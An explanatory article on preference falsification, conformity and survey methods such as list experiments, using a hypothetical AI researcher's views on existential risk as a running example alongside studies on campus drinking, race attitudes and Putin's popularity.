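# Gaps between anonymous and public expressions of belief as a sign of conformity

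## What counts as a gap between private and public views?

People sometimes give one opinion on an anonymous questionnaire and a different one when others can identify them. Psychologists, economists and survey researchers study these gaps because they may be a sign of conformity, with people saying what their group expects to hear. The same question arises about artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, who disagree about how dangerous AI could become and have given their views both in anonymous surveys and under their own names.

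Ruth, a hypothetical university researcher who trains language models, fills in an anonymous survey of her field. One question asks how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. She ticks "10%". A month later, she is on a conference panel when someone in the audience raises the same risk. She replies that it is "not worth worrying about".

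Ruth's *private belief* is what she thinks, whether or not she says it to anyone. Her *public statement* is what she says where others can tie it to her name. If she thinks the risk is worth worrying about but told the panel otherwise for fear of looking foolish, she engaged in *preference falsification*, which means stating a view other than one's own because of social pressure. The economist Timur Kuran, who coined the term, defines it in a passage of his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* that Econlib reproduces as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference", where the private preference is what the person would express without social pressure. Kuran had in mind preferences for a policy or a regime, but the idea extends easily to beliefs about facts, such as a probability.

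If Ruth had passed the microphone along without answering, that would have been *self-censorship*, which is keeping silent about a view one holds without stating a false one. Self-censorship is harder to detect by comparing statements, because there is no public one to compare with the survey answer. Self-censorship and false statements often occur together. Researchers at Northwestern University interviewed 1,452 students there and at the University of Michigan, and according to Econlib 88 percent said they had pretended to hold more progressive views than they did in order to succeed socially or academically. Seventy-eight percent said they censored themselves about gender identity. The question about pretending asked whether students had *ever* done so, so the 88 percent includes those who did it only once.

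*Sensitivity bias* is the error in a survey estimate that arises because people fear that others will judge or punish them for their answers. The term comes from *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020), which treats the more familiar "social desirability bias" as one form of it. Suppose Ruth privately puts the risk at 30% but ticks "10%" because she suspects that the organisers can trace her form. If enough of her colleagues do the same, the survey's average will be too low. Preference falsification can occur without sensitivity bias, which is an error in the estimate rather than something a person does. If half the respondents lower their answers by five points and half raise them by five, all of them have falsified their views, but the average is still right.

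Ruth's two answers also may not count as a gap, because "10%" is a probability and "not worth worrying about" is a judgement about priorities. Someone could sincerely hold both, for example if they think nobody can do anything about the risk. Two statements show a gap only if they conflict as answers to the same question, so the best comparison asks the same people an identically worded question in both settings.

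### Confidential, anonymous, attributable, broadcast

People use "anonymous" loosely, for arrangements that give respondents quite different protection. An answer is *confidential* if the surveyor knows who gave it and promises not to tell. It is *anonymous* if nobody, including the surveyor, can connect it to the person who gave it. A statement is *attributable* if listeners can connect it to the speaker's name, and *broadcast* if it reaches a wide audience that the speaker does not choose.

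Whether a remark can be attributed and how many people hear it can vary separately, so settings can't be ranked on a single scale from safe to exposed. Ruth's remark to the head of her laboratory over lunch is attributable, but only one person hears it. Her panel answer is attributable and broadcast. If a newspaper quotes her as "a researcher in the field", her words are broadcast, but only the reporter knows they are hers. The lunch may constrain her more than the panel does, because the head of the laboratory decides whether to renew her contract. A comparison of "private" with "public" answers therefore depends a good deal on which settings the researchers chose.

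The student interviews were confidential, but each student faced an interviewer and had to trust that nothing would get out. Students could also have said what they thought the interviewer wanted to hear. An anonymous form removes the need for that trust only if respondents believe it is anonymous. A survey link unique to each email address looks traceable even if the organisers never trace it, and in a small field a respondent's employer, country and year of graduation may be enough to identify her.

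Even an anonymous answer that nobody can trace is a statement to an audience, because the surveyor will read it and probably publish the totals. Ruth may choose her answer to push the published average up or down. She may also not try very hard. In *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports*, Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues (2012) note that people admit to more socially inappropriate attitudes and behaviour when they answer completely anonymously. Researchers have often taken this as proof of greater honesty, but Lelkes and colleagues object that more admissions do not show more accurate answers. According to a British Psychological Society summary, they warn that guaranteed anonymity may allow students to give half-hearted answers when they fill in questionnaires to meet a course requirement. They also thought that face-to-face interviews under a promise of confidentiality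 might avoid the problem. It is hard to say how far any of this applies to professionals who volunteer for a survey about their own field, but it is a reason not to assume that the most anonymous answer is always the best one.

An anonymous answer is thus a proxy for private belief, usually a better one than a panel remark. Some philosophers of social science would even doubt that it approximates any fixed inner quantity. Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, criticise most social scientists for treating beliefs as hidden internal states to be inferred from behaviour or self-reports. Following Daniel Dennett, they regard beliefs as something people attribute to one another, and to themselves, to coordinate their expectations. On that view, a questionnaire that takes Ruth out of her normal social surroundings does not necessarily capture what she *really*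 thinks. Even on the ordinary notion of belief, Ruth may have had no figure in mind until she reached the question on the form.

### Compliance and internalisation

Even a survey that measured private belief perfectly would not show how people formed that belief. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman came to this problem through his doctoral research in the early 1950s, which he describes in a memoir of his work, *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006). Seventh-grade pupils heard a talk about comic books that contradicted their opinions, then wrote essays giving their own views. Kelman pressed some of them strongly to support the speaker, with an attractive and assured reward for doing so, and left others much freer to choose. The pressured pupils conformed more in their essays, but separate questionnaires filled in before and after showed that the freer pupils had changed their minds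 more.

Kelman later named three processes that he thought lay behind such results. In *compliance*, a person who privately disagrees goes along in public to win approval or avoid a penalty. *Processes of Opinion Change* (Kelman, 1961) gives the example of someone who is careful to express only "correct" opinions to gain entry to a social set or keep a government job. In *internalisation*, the person comes to believe what the group believes because it fits values they already hold. In *identification*, which Kelman described as an intermediate process, someone adopts an opinion because it goes with a role or relationship that matters to their sense of who they are. A mild case would be a recruit who takes on the outlook of a profession along with its habits. Such a person believes the opinion in private too, although it tends to come to mind only when the role does.

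Kelman tested the scheme in an experiment reported in *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (1958). Black first-year college students listened to one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The recordings presented the speaker as having power over rewards and penalties, as attractive to be associated with, as a credible expert, or as none of these. The students then gave their attitudes on three questionnaires: one when the speaker was on their minds and could observe their answers, one when the speaker was on their minds but could not observe them, and one when neither was true. Kelman reports that students who had heard the powerful speaker showed a changed attitude only under observation. Those who had heard the attractive speaker showed it as long as the speaker was on their minds, and those who had heard the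 expert showed it on all three questionnaires.

An anonymous form does roughly what the third questionnaire did. It removes the observer, so it should also remove any opinion people expressed only for the observer's benefit. It may not remove opinions that rest on identification. If Ruth is invited to answer an anonymous survey *as an AI researcher*, she has no observer but is reminded of her role, so she may well still express an opinion she holds as part of that role.

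Compliance can also turn into belief. In Ross and Wang's account of Kuran's theory, people who keep voicing a false preference sometimes change their private one to match, which ends the discomfort of being insincere. *Addicted to Conforming* (Zulfiqar, 2026) offers a formal model in which each misrepresentation makes the next psychologically easier. Both claims are theoretical, and neither gives a rate at which pretence becomes habit or conviction. If they are right, a survey could find a wide gap among people in their first year in a field and a narrow one among the same people ten years later, even if none of them had learned anything new about the subject.

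### An experiment with private answers

Comparing public and anonymous answers can partly distinguish two sources of conformity. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, defined *normative* influence as pressure to conform to the positive expectations of another person, a group or even oneself. They defined *informational* influence as influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". Someone under normative influence may say things she disbelieves, but if the influence is informational, she has changed her estimate of the facts, perhaps sensibly.

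Deutsch and Gerard used a task devised by the psychologist Solomon Asch. A subject has to say which of three lines matches a given line in length, which is easy, but first hears other participants, who are working for the experimenter, agree on a plainly wrong answer. Deutsch and Gerard tested versions of this task on 101 students at New York University. Each student went through two series of 18 judgements, one with the lines in view and one from memory, and in each series the others were unanimously wrong 12 times. A student who conformed every time would have made 24 errors.

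In the face-to-face version, the student sat with three confederates and answered aloud. In the anonymous version, four real students sat separated by partitions and answered by pressing buttons. Each thought they were "Subject No. 3" and that the lights on the panel showed the choices of the other three, but a hidden accomplice controlled the lights. Students made an average of 7.08 errors in the direction of the group face to face and 5.92 anonymously.

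Anonymity reduced errors, and Deutsch and Gerard found the difference statistically significant, although only thirteen students took part in each of these two conditions. But much of the conformity remained. They cite Asch's finding that people who did the task alone averaged well under one error. If that baseline, which comes from a different experiment, holds here, the group caused about six errors per student face to face, and the private setting removed little more than one of them. Measuring conformity by the gap alone would therefore have captured only about a fifth of it.

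Deutsch and Gerard took the remaining errors as a sign of informational influence, meaning that students doubted their own eyes because three other people saw something else. Some of the influence was probably normative. In questionnaires after the experiment, many students showed that they had not realised the others could not identify their answers, so for them the partition hid only the others' facial reactions. Students were also telling the experimenter their answer when they pressed the button. For both reasons, an error made behind a partition does not prove that the student believed the wrong answer.

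In another version of the experiment, anonymity seemed to protect students even less from group pressure. Deutsch and Gerard kept the partitions and buttons but told students that they belonged to one of twenty competing groups, and that each member of the five most accurate groups would win a pair of tickets to a Broadway play. Errors rose to 12.47, more than half of the possible total. Seven of the fifteen students mentioned, unprompted, a feeling of obligation to the others. Deutsch and Gerard argued that the prize gave students no reason to treat the others' answers as better evidence, because the others had seemed just as able and willing to answer correctly without it. The students' remarks about obligation lend this some support, and suggest that people can feel bound to a group that cannot see them.

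Students who recorded their own judgement before seeing the others' were much harder to sway. With the partitions up, those who first wrote it on an erasable pad that nobody else would read averaged 3.90 errors, compared with 1.38 for those who wrote it on a signed sheet for the experimenter. Being on record can evidently protect an independent opinion as well as suppress one.

### What a gap can and cannot reveal

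Comparing public statements with anonymous answers can reveal compliance, the kind of conformity that stops when nobody is watching. It cannot detect conformity that people have internalised or distinguish it from agreement based on evidence, because in both cases people give the same answer privately and publicly. If Ruth says "10%" on the form and on the panel, she may have worked through the arguments, or she may have spent five years in a laboratory where everybody says 10%, and she might not know which explains her answer.

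The line between those two histories is not sharp either. Deutsch and Gerard compare relying on other people's judgement with consulting a measuring instrument that has always been right before, which is not giving in to pressure. But people's judgements are weaker evidence when they have relied on one another. Twenty colleagues who each reached 10% separately provide much more evidence than twenty who each adjusted towards the other nineteen, yet an anonymous survey would return the same figure for both groups. Kelman also refused to equate internalisation with rationality, since people can internalise a belief because it fits a view of the world that was already unreasonable.

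People hold opposite suspicions about AI researchers. Some suspect that researchers, especially those at frontier AI companies (the companies that develop the most capable models), worry more than they admit because employers or colleagues would disapprove. Others suspect that alarm is itself a group norm, and that in some circles people who doubt the danger keep quiet. Ruth, with her 10% and her shrug on the panel, fits the first suspicion, while a colleague who ticks "1%" and then tells the panel that she lies awake at night would fit the second. A well-run anonymous survey could detect both gaps, but it would miss a researcher who picked up alarm or indifference from her friends and now sincerely feels it.

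## How can a group come to say what few of its members believe?

When Ruth dismisses the risk on a panel, worried researchers in the audience hear one more expert who seems unworried. Some of them then keep quiet, which makes worry look even more eccentric to Ruth. Timur Kuran built his theory of preference falsification on this kind of feedback. In *Chameleon voters and public choice* (1987), he modelled a society that votes openly while pressure groups compete for its support. He concluded that a policy few people advocate in private could win strong public support, and that a secret ballot would prevent this.

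### Reputation against integrity

According to Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), people deciding what to say may care about which side wins (intrinsic utility), what others will think of them (reputational utility), and whether they are being true to themselves (expressive utility). *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) leaves out intrinsic utility because one person's voice has almost no effect on the outcome in a large society, so people trade off reputation against integrity.

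Let *x* be a person's private preference, from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely for the opposition). Let *S* be the share of the public that she expects to side openly with the opposition. She sides with the opposition herself when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

F(S) is the reputational benefit of supporting the opposition, and f(1 − S) is the reputational benefit of supporting the government. Each grows with the number of people on that side, who give one another company and a sense of importance. N is the satisfaction she gets from integrity, which increases as her public position gets closer to her private one. As S rises, the left side of the inequality grows and the right side shrinks, so there is usually some level of opposition at which she switches to supporting it. That level is her *threshold*, and it is lower for people who dislike the government more.

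Integrity matters because without it people would join whichever side rewarded them more, as they do in an earlier theory by the economist Gordon Tullock. But when the Shah of Iran was losing power in 1978 and 1979, his supporters did not all desert him at once, and some held out at great risk even after he fell. Kuran's explanation is that those who sincerely preferred the Shah found it hardest to pretend otherwise.

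Public opinion can therefore stay the same while the conditions for its collapse build up. Kuran describes several imaginary societies that all look unanimous because nobody openly opposes the government. In the most stable one, no change in expectations could start a revolution. If private opinion then moves against the government, a revolution becomes possible, but only if people come to expect more than half of the public to side with the opposition. Support for the opposition then climbs to 80 percent. If the opposition also becomes better at rewarding its supporters, an expected share above 20 percent is enough, and support climbs to 100 percent. Discontent may not be enough to make people speak out. In another of Kuran's examples, nobody openly supports the opposition even though a fifth of the population wants its programme as strongly as the model allows.

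The theory also covers opinions that last. According to a summary by the philosopher Loren Lomasky, Kuran's book uses it to explain why communism fell so suddenly, but also why India's caste system survived for centuries and why few Americans openly opposed affirmative action.

### Ten colleagues

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 potential rioters to show how much can depend on one person's threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. For a smaller example, suppose that Ruth and nine colleagues in her laboratory all privately think AI risk deserves more attention, but nobody there has ever said so. Their thresholds for speaking up are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9.

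Tom, whose threshold is 0, raises the subject at a meeting. Ruth's threshold is 1, so she agrees with him. Two people have now spoken, which is enough for the colleague with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten have said what they think.

Suppose that Ruth's contract is up for renewal, and her threshold rises from 1 to 2. Tom still speaks, but Ruth and the colleague whose threshold was already 2 both wait for a second speaker. The other seven have higher thresholds, so Tom remains the only speaker. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, and nobody's private belief has changed. Yet a visitor would conclude that the first laboratory was full of worried people and that the second had one eccentric. Granovetter warned that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". The arithmetic would be the same in a laboratory where alarm was the norm and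 all ten privately doubted it.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the general condition for a movement to reach everyone. For every number *L* from zero to one less than the size of the group, more than *L* people must have a threshold of *L* or below. Ruth's laboratory originally meets this condition. After her threshold rises, only Tom has a threshold of 1 or below, so the condition fails, but only at *L* = 1. A group can also be very willing on average and still stay silent. For example, if all ten colleagues had a threshold of 1, nobody would go first.

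The example probably makes silence look more fragile than it is, because it assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko ran simulations in which people sometimes joined too early or failed to join when their threshold was met. Average error rates of only a few percent removed most of the unpredictability. In Ruth's laboratory, for instance, if any of the nine silent colleagues blurted out their view, there would be two speakers, and everyone else would follow.

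### Votes with and without names

A recent experiment at the University of California, Berkeley, supports Kuran's claim about open voting. In *Threshold Disclosure in Collective Decisions*, Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht (2026) asked students to vote on whether transgender women should be allowed to compete in women's collegiate sports, and told them that the university's chancellor would see the totals. Liberals in the sample outnumbered conservatives by about ten to one, and voting against participation was the socially controversial choice.

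Some students, chosen at random, voted anonymously, while others knew their votes would appear beside their names. Public voting raised abstention by 70 percent and changed the result from a majority of votes against participation to a majority in favor. A student who abstained only because her name would appear was censoring herself, and one who voted against her own view for that reason was falsifying her preference.

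In a third group, each student set a threshold, and her vote would become public only if at least that share of voters had voted the same way. These students voted much as the anonymous group did, yet one in three had their votes revealed, including some who had taken the controversial side. Some open letters rely on a similar safety in numbers.

But people who wait for others to agree before speaking are not necessarily afraid. Braghieri and colleagues point out that when many others vote the same way, their votes are also evidence that one's own judgement was correct. Deutsch and Gerard described this as informational influence. Rasmusen (1998), in a review of Kuran's book, remarked that the book mentions such learning from others but does not fully link it to the three kinds of utility. A sudden wave of agreement may therefore come from people revealing beliefs they had hidden or from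 people changing their minds.

### Pluralistic ignorance

In *pluralistic ignorance*, most members of a group misjudge what most members privately think. Preference falsification doesn't require this mistake, since it can occur among people who know exactly what their colleagues think. The psychologist Dale Miller's review, *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), credits the concept to the social psychologist Floyd Allport, whose 1924 textbook described a mistaken impression that everyone shares an opinion. Miller dates the term to a 1931 book by Daniel Katz and Allport, while Kuran, in *Now out of Never* (1991), credits it to a 1932 study by Richard Schanck. Katz and Allport had surveyed students at Syracuse University, where many fraternity members had no objection to admitting students from minorities but thought that the other members did.

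EBSCO's *Pluralistic ignorance* gives the example of a confused student who does not ask a question because nobody else seems confused. If nobody in the class understands, each student knows her own silence hides confusion but takes the others' silence as a sign that they understand.

The best-known evidence comes from four studies of drinking at Princeton University that Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller reported in 1993. In the first, students used an 11-point scale to rate how comfortable they felt with drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought the average student felt. On average, they rated themselves at about 5.3 and the average student at about 7.0. If the sample was typical and the answers were honest, the students overestimated how comfortable the average student was. In the second study, students also thought they were less comfortable than their friends, so the error did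 not come only from guessing about strangers.

In the third study, which followed students over a semester, the men's attitudes moved towards what they wrongly believed to be the norm, while the women's did not. Men who internalised the imagined norm would no longer show a gap between their private and public answers. In the fourth study, students who thought their views were unusual tended to feel more alienated from the university.

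Sensitivity bias could produce some of the same pattern. Students who thought the researchers disapproved of drinking might have understated their own comfort with it while guessing honestly about everyone else's. A later experiment makes it less likely that this bias explains the whole pattern. In *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, Schroeder and Prentice (1998) had some new students discuss pluralistic ignorance and others discuss how to make decisions about drinking. Four to six months later, the first group reported drinking less than the second. These were also self-reports, but both groups had discussed alcohol.

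People can misjudge one another without anybody lying. Hobart and William Smith Colleges' *Students overestimate alcohol abuse* describes research on more than 75,000 students at 130 colleges and universities, in which sometimes more than 70 percent of students overestimated their peers' drinking. One of the researchers thought that students based their guesses on the few most visible drinkers. A student who disliked heavy drinking, and would have said so to anyone who asked, could still misjudge the norm because parties are easier to notice than students studying in the library.

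People can also lie about their views without misjudging anyone else's. In a 2024 interview with Mounk, *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, Kuran gave the example of Jews in Spain five hundred years ago who pretended to be Christians because they feared the Inquisition. They could have been right about what their neighbours believed and still had good reason to pretend.

The two problems call for different remedies. Brauer and Isenberg (2025), in *What If Most Americans Are Pro-Diversity After All?*, hope that accurate information about their peers' beliefs will embolden people to act more inclusively. Such information might help Ruth if she wrongly thinks her colleagues would laugh at her, but it would do little if she is right that the head of the laboratory would not renew her contract.

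### Hidden opinions in hindsight

Kuran developed his theory largely to explain why revolutions surprise people. In September 1977, sixteen months before the end of the Iranian monarchy, a CIA study judged the Shah's position to be very secure. Kuran notes that even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Kuran thinks the Shah helped start the collapse by relaxing repression, which made it safer to speak.

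Critics can reply that hidden opposition is very easy to find after a government has fallen, because people are then assumed to have been pretending, whereas if the government survives, they are said to have been content or not yet at their thresholds. The theory itself gives a reason to distrust much of the evidence, because after a revolution people have an incentive to exaggerate how early they turned against the old government. Kuran reports, for instance, that many Iranians privately resented having to join the Shah's political party, but he relies on accounts from after the revolution and admits in a note that people who served a fallen regime have good reason to say they did so out of fear. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, also complains that important things were lost between abstract threshold models and popular accounts of the Arab Spring as a "Twitter Revolution".

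Kuran argues that one can predict that such surprises will happen, but not when. *Now out of Never* lists continued surprises among the theory's predictions, and Kuran (1995) made the same claim in his title, *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*. In the interview with Mounk, he pointed out that before the street vendor Mohamed Bouazizi set himself on fire in Tunisia, dozens of others had done so without bringing down the government. Bouazizi's death was different partly because the footage went viral, but nobody knew beforehand how many Tunisians were waiting for others to go first.

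This is a reasonable answer about timing, but it leaves the theory hard to refute. People in a calm country may be hiding their opinions or may have nothing to hide, and the theory allows for both. After the 2016 presidential election, Kuran raised the possibility that a cascade would move American opinion sharply to the right. Eight years later, Mounk told him that this clearly had not happened, but Kuran had only called it possible, and neither outcome could refute that.

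A better test would measure private opinion before anyone knows how events will turn out. Some communist governments commissioned opinion research but kept the results to themselves. Czechoslovakia's official bulletin, which Kuran quotes in *Now out of Never*, carried a reminder to researchers that it was "not meant for the public, which means not even for your friends". In 1989, Kuran hoped that work at the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, would make it possible to track hidden discontent. He also saw that publishing the results could start a revolution or prompt the government to prevent one.

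## How does a list experiment detect views that people will not admit?

People who hide an opinion from their neighbours may hide it from a pollster too. In a *list experiment*, respondents see a list of statements and report only how many are true of them, so researchers can estimate how common a view is without learning who holds it.

Suppose a professional society wants to know how many AI researchers agree with the sensitive statement "I think the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI is worth worrying about". It draws 1,000 members at random and randomly splits them in half. The control group sees three harmless statements: "I have taught a university course", "I work from home at least once a week" and "I have lived in more than one country". The treatment group sees the same three plus the sensitive one. Members report only how many of the statements are true for them. If Ruth,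 who is in the treatment group, has taught a course, has lived in two countries and privately agrees with the sensitive statement, she answers "three", and nobody reading her form can tell which three she means.

The average count is 1.60 in the control group and 1.85 in the treatment group. Because the lists were assigned at random, the harmless statements should be true of both groups about equally often, so the extra 0.25 must come from the sensitive statement. Each person who agrees with that statement adds one to the group's total, so the society estimates that 25 percent of members agree with it. Statisticians call this calculation the *difference in means*.

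J. D. Miller developed the list experiment, also known as the item count technique, in a 1984 doctoral thesis on surveys of deviant behaviour. Blair and Imai (2012), in *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments*, trace a variant to a 1979 paper by Raghavarao and Federer, and say political scientists first used a list experiment in the 1991 National Race and Politics Survey. Interviewers asked one group how many of three things made them angry or upset: a higher tax on gasoline, million-dollar salaries for athletes, and pollution by large corporations. A second group heard the same list plus "a black family moving next door to you", and a third heard the original list plus black leaders asking the government for affirmative action. Kuklinski, Cobb and Gilens (1997), in *Racial Attitudes and the "New South"*, used the answers to test the popular claim that white southerners had become no more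 prejudiced than other white Americans, and concluded that prejudice in the South was still high.

### The price of privacy

The society's 25 percent is much less certain than an ordinary survey result would be. The *standard error* of an estimate measures how far it typically strays from the true figure because of who happened to be in the sample. If the counts in each half have a standard deviation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is

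√(0.9²/500 + 0.9²/500) ≈ 0.057

or 5.7 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 14 to 36 percent.

The society also puts the sensitive statement to 1,000 other members as a direct question, and 15 percent agree with it. The standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85/1,000), or only about 1.1 points. The gap between the two estimates is 10 points, with a standard error of about 5.8 points and a confidence interval from about −1 to 21, so the society can't rule out that nobody is hiding their worry. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points, it would need about 2,600 people for the list experiment and another 2,600 for the direct question.

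Blair and colleagues give a formula that shows where the uncertainty comes from. When *N* respondents are split equally between the two lists, the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) is

[π(1 − π) + 4V + 4C] / (N − 1)

Here π is the true share of people who hold the sensitive view, V is the variance of the harmless count, and C is the covariance between that count and the sensitive view. In the society's survey, V is 0.81, so 4V is 3.24, while π(1 − π) is only 0.19. Nearly all of the uncertainty therefore comes from the statements about teaching and working from home, which don't interest the society.

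The society could reduce V by choosing harmless statements that are rarely true of the same people, such as "I work mainly in industry" and "I work mainly at a university". If exactly one harmless statement were true of every member, V would be zero, but anyone who answered "two" would reveal her view of the sensitive statement. The variation that makes the estimate imprecise also protects respondents, so a designer can remove only some of it.

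Researchers therefore have to choose between bias and variance. Recruiting more people makes a list estimate more precise, but it doesn't make anyone answer a direct question more honestly. If the list experiment works as intended and each survey has 1,000 people, the direct question has the larger typical error only when dishonest answers shift its result by more than about 5.6 points. With 4,000 people in each survey, that threshold falls to about 2.8 points. In a small population, the list experiment may be too imprecise to be useful. If a frontier AI company had 200 researchers and all of them took part, the standard error would be nearly 13 points.

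The 1991 survey had the same problem. According to Blair and Imai, the standard error for the item about a black family was 5.0 points, but it would have been 0.7 for a direct question that produced the same estimate from as many people. People may be more likely to answer a list experiment than a direct question. In a 1994 survey, 6.5 percent of respondents did not answer a direct question about affirmative action, but everyone answered the list version.

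### What respondents have to do

The difference in means is right on average only if two assumptions hold. The first, *no design effect*, is that adding the sensitive item does not change how many of the harmless items people count. People can lie about the harmless items, as long as they would report the same number of them on either list. The assumption fails if people judge the items against one another, for example if a gasoline tax seems less upsetting once the list also mentions race.

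The second assumption, *no liars*, is that people count the sensitive item truthfully. Blair and colleagues point out that this fails when people cannot admit the truth to themselves. It can also fail when a truthful count would reveal someone's view. In the 1991 control group, 38.5 percent of people said that all three items upset them. For anyone like that in the treatment group who also objected to black neighbours, the truthful answer was "four", which would reveal the objection, so they might have said "three" instead. This is a *ceiling effect*. In a *floor effect*, only the sensitive item applies to someone, and she answers "none" because she fears that "one" would reveal her view. Both effects make the estimate too low. To avoid them, researchers usually include one harmless item that applies to most people, one that applies to few, and two that rarely apply to the same person.

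Blair and Imai devised a way to test for design effects by looking for impossible results. If both assumptions hold, researchers can use the two groups' counts to estimate the share of people of each type, such as those to whom two harmless items and the sensitive one apply. None of these shares can be negative. In the 1991 survey, 1.4 percent of the control group answered "none". The treatment group heard one more item that could upset them, so at most about the same percentage should have answered "none". But 3.0 percent of those who heard about a black family did. The estimated share of people upset by that item alone was therefore −1.7 percent. Blair and Imai calculated that such a result was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.022, against a threshold of 0.025) and rejected the assumption of no design effect.

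This weakens one of the best-known early applications of the method. Across all white respondents, the estimate for the black family item was only 6.8 percent, not clearly different from zero. Some respondents had also apparently changed their answers to the other items. The affirmative action item, with an estimate of 49.5 percent, passed the test. Blair and Imai also confirmed Kuklinski and colleagues' finding that affirmative action angered white southerners more than other white Americans.

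Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the test can miss a design effect if the sample is small, if about half of the respondents hold the sensitive view, or if some people raise their counts while others lower them.

Finding out *who* hides a view is harder still. Gilens, Sniderman and Kuklinski compared direct and list answers about affirmative action in the 1994 survey and found that liberals especially understated their anger when asked directly. Blair and Imai reanalysed the data and found that education mattered more than party. People without a college education hid far more anger than college graduates, whichever party they supported. But they warn that college-educated Democrats may look honest only because they were more likely to lie on the list as well.

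### Counts that are too high or too low

Careless answers can look like hidden opinions. If people pick a number at random, their counts average 1.5 on a list of three items and 2.0 on a list of four, so they add 0.5 to the difference, as if half of them held the sensitive view. Suppose that 5 percent of a population holds a view and one respondent in ten answers at random. The list estimate will be 9.5 percent. If people answered a direct question honestly and 5 percent admitted the view, a researcher who compared the two figures might conclude that people were lying. *Hidden Topics* (2026), which applies list experiments to language models, warns of a similar error, in which a model reports a higher count just because the list is longer.

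Some respondents may also lower their counts on purpose. Rinken, Pasadas-del-Amo and Trujillo-Carmona (2024), in *A Scent of Strategy*, asked 1,965 people in Spain how many of several groups they felt antipathy towards. The control list consisted of labour unionists, multi-millionaires, compulsive gamblers and drug dealers, and the treatment list added immigrants. The list estimate of antipathy towards immigrants was 12.4 percent, slightly below the 15.9 percent who admitted it when asked directly. Among left-of-centre respondents, the direct question gave 5 percent and the list gave −11 percent, which means that those shown the longer list reported disliking fewer groups on average.

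Rinken and colleagues suspect that some left-wing respondents wanted to make it absolutely clear that they were not hostile to immigrants. An honest count could not show this, because a person who answers "two" might be counting immigrants. To distance herself from the sensitive item, she has to leave out harmless ones too. Confusion seems a less likely explanation, since the longer list slowed left-wing respondents about as much as everyone else, yet only the left-wing respondents produced a negative estimate. That estimate could still be a fluke, because it differed from zero only at the 90 percent confidence level and came from one subgroup of a survey whose overall results passed Blair and Imai's test.

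A list experiment can also miss false answers when a view is embarrassing in one part of a population and expected in another. Suppose half of the society's members work where worrying about AI looks foolish, and the other half work where not worrying looks irresponsible. If 10 percent of each half lie to fit in, the false answers cancel out, and even a perfect list experiment would show no gap. Hatz and Randahl (2024), in *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups*, simulated such populations and found that estimates of sensitivity bias moved towards zero. They recommend working out in advance which groups might lie in which direction and analysing them separately, although this makes the samples smaller and the estimates less certain.

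Researchers can check some of this by asking everyone both the list question and the direct question, as *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) recommends. If nobody falsely claims a view, then everyone who admits it directly should also count it on the list, and the list estimate among those people should be 100 percent. A much lower figure suggests something has gone wrong. Hatz and Randahl add that it may also mean some people felt pressure to claim a view they did not hold. They think researchers may have mistaken such cases for failed experiments and left them unpublished.

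### Two lists instead of one

In a *double-list experiment*, everyone answers two lists of harmless items, and researchers add the sensitive item to one of the lists, chosen at random for each person. Each person is therefore in the treatment group for one list and the control group for the other. Averaging the two estimates roughly halves the variance. In the professional society's survey, this would reduce the standard error from 5.7 points to about 4.0, making a 10-point gap statistically significant.

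Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used this design to ask participants in paid online studies whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete one. They chose the harmless items after two pilot surveys, and respondents had to get a practice count right before they could begin, which should reduce random answers. The double list gave an estimate of 14.2 percent among 1,996 respondents, and the direct question gave 11.3 percent among 504 others. The difference was not statistically significant.

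Sehgal and colleagues also had records of what some workers did, and these suggest that use was more common than the workers' answers indicated. Among 408 weekly ChatGPT users who shared their chat histories and study records, 68.4 percent had used ChatGPT to help with a study at least once. About 63 percent of the people surveyed said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. If those people behaved like the 408, about 43 percent of the whole sample had used it on a study, three times the list estimate. The 408 may have been unusual, and many workers could have forgotten, since ChatGPT had helped with only 1 percent of the 408 workers' submissions. A list experiment protects people who are afraid to answer, but it cannot correct for forgetting, so two estimates can agree even when both are far too low.

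### How popular is Vladimir Putin?

Russians who oppose their president may be afraid to tell a pollster, so his approval rating is an obvious subject for a list experiment. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues first ran one in January 2015, published the results in 2017, and describe it in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023). Half of a national sample said how many of three living politicians they supported, and the other half answered the same question with Putin added to the list. The averages were 1.11 and 1.92, and the difference gives an estimated approval rate of 81 percent. When interviewers asked directly, 86 percent approved. The gap between the two rates was not statistically significant, and a second list, made up of past leaders such as Stalin and Yeltsin, gave a similar result. Frye and colleagues concluded that most of Putin's support was sincere.

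They repeated the work in 2020 and 2021, when Putin's approval was lower and the state had become more openly repressive. This time the list estimates were 9 to 23 points below the direct ones. If these gaps measured preference falsification, Putin's true support in early 2021 may have been as low as 40 percent.

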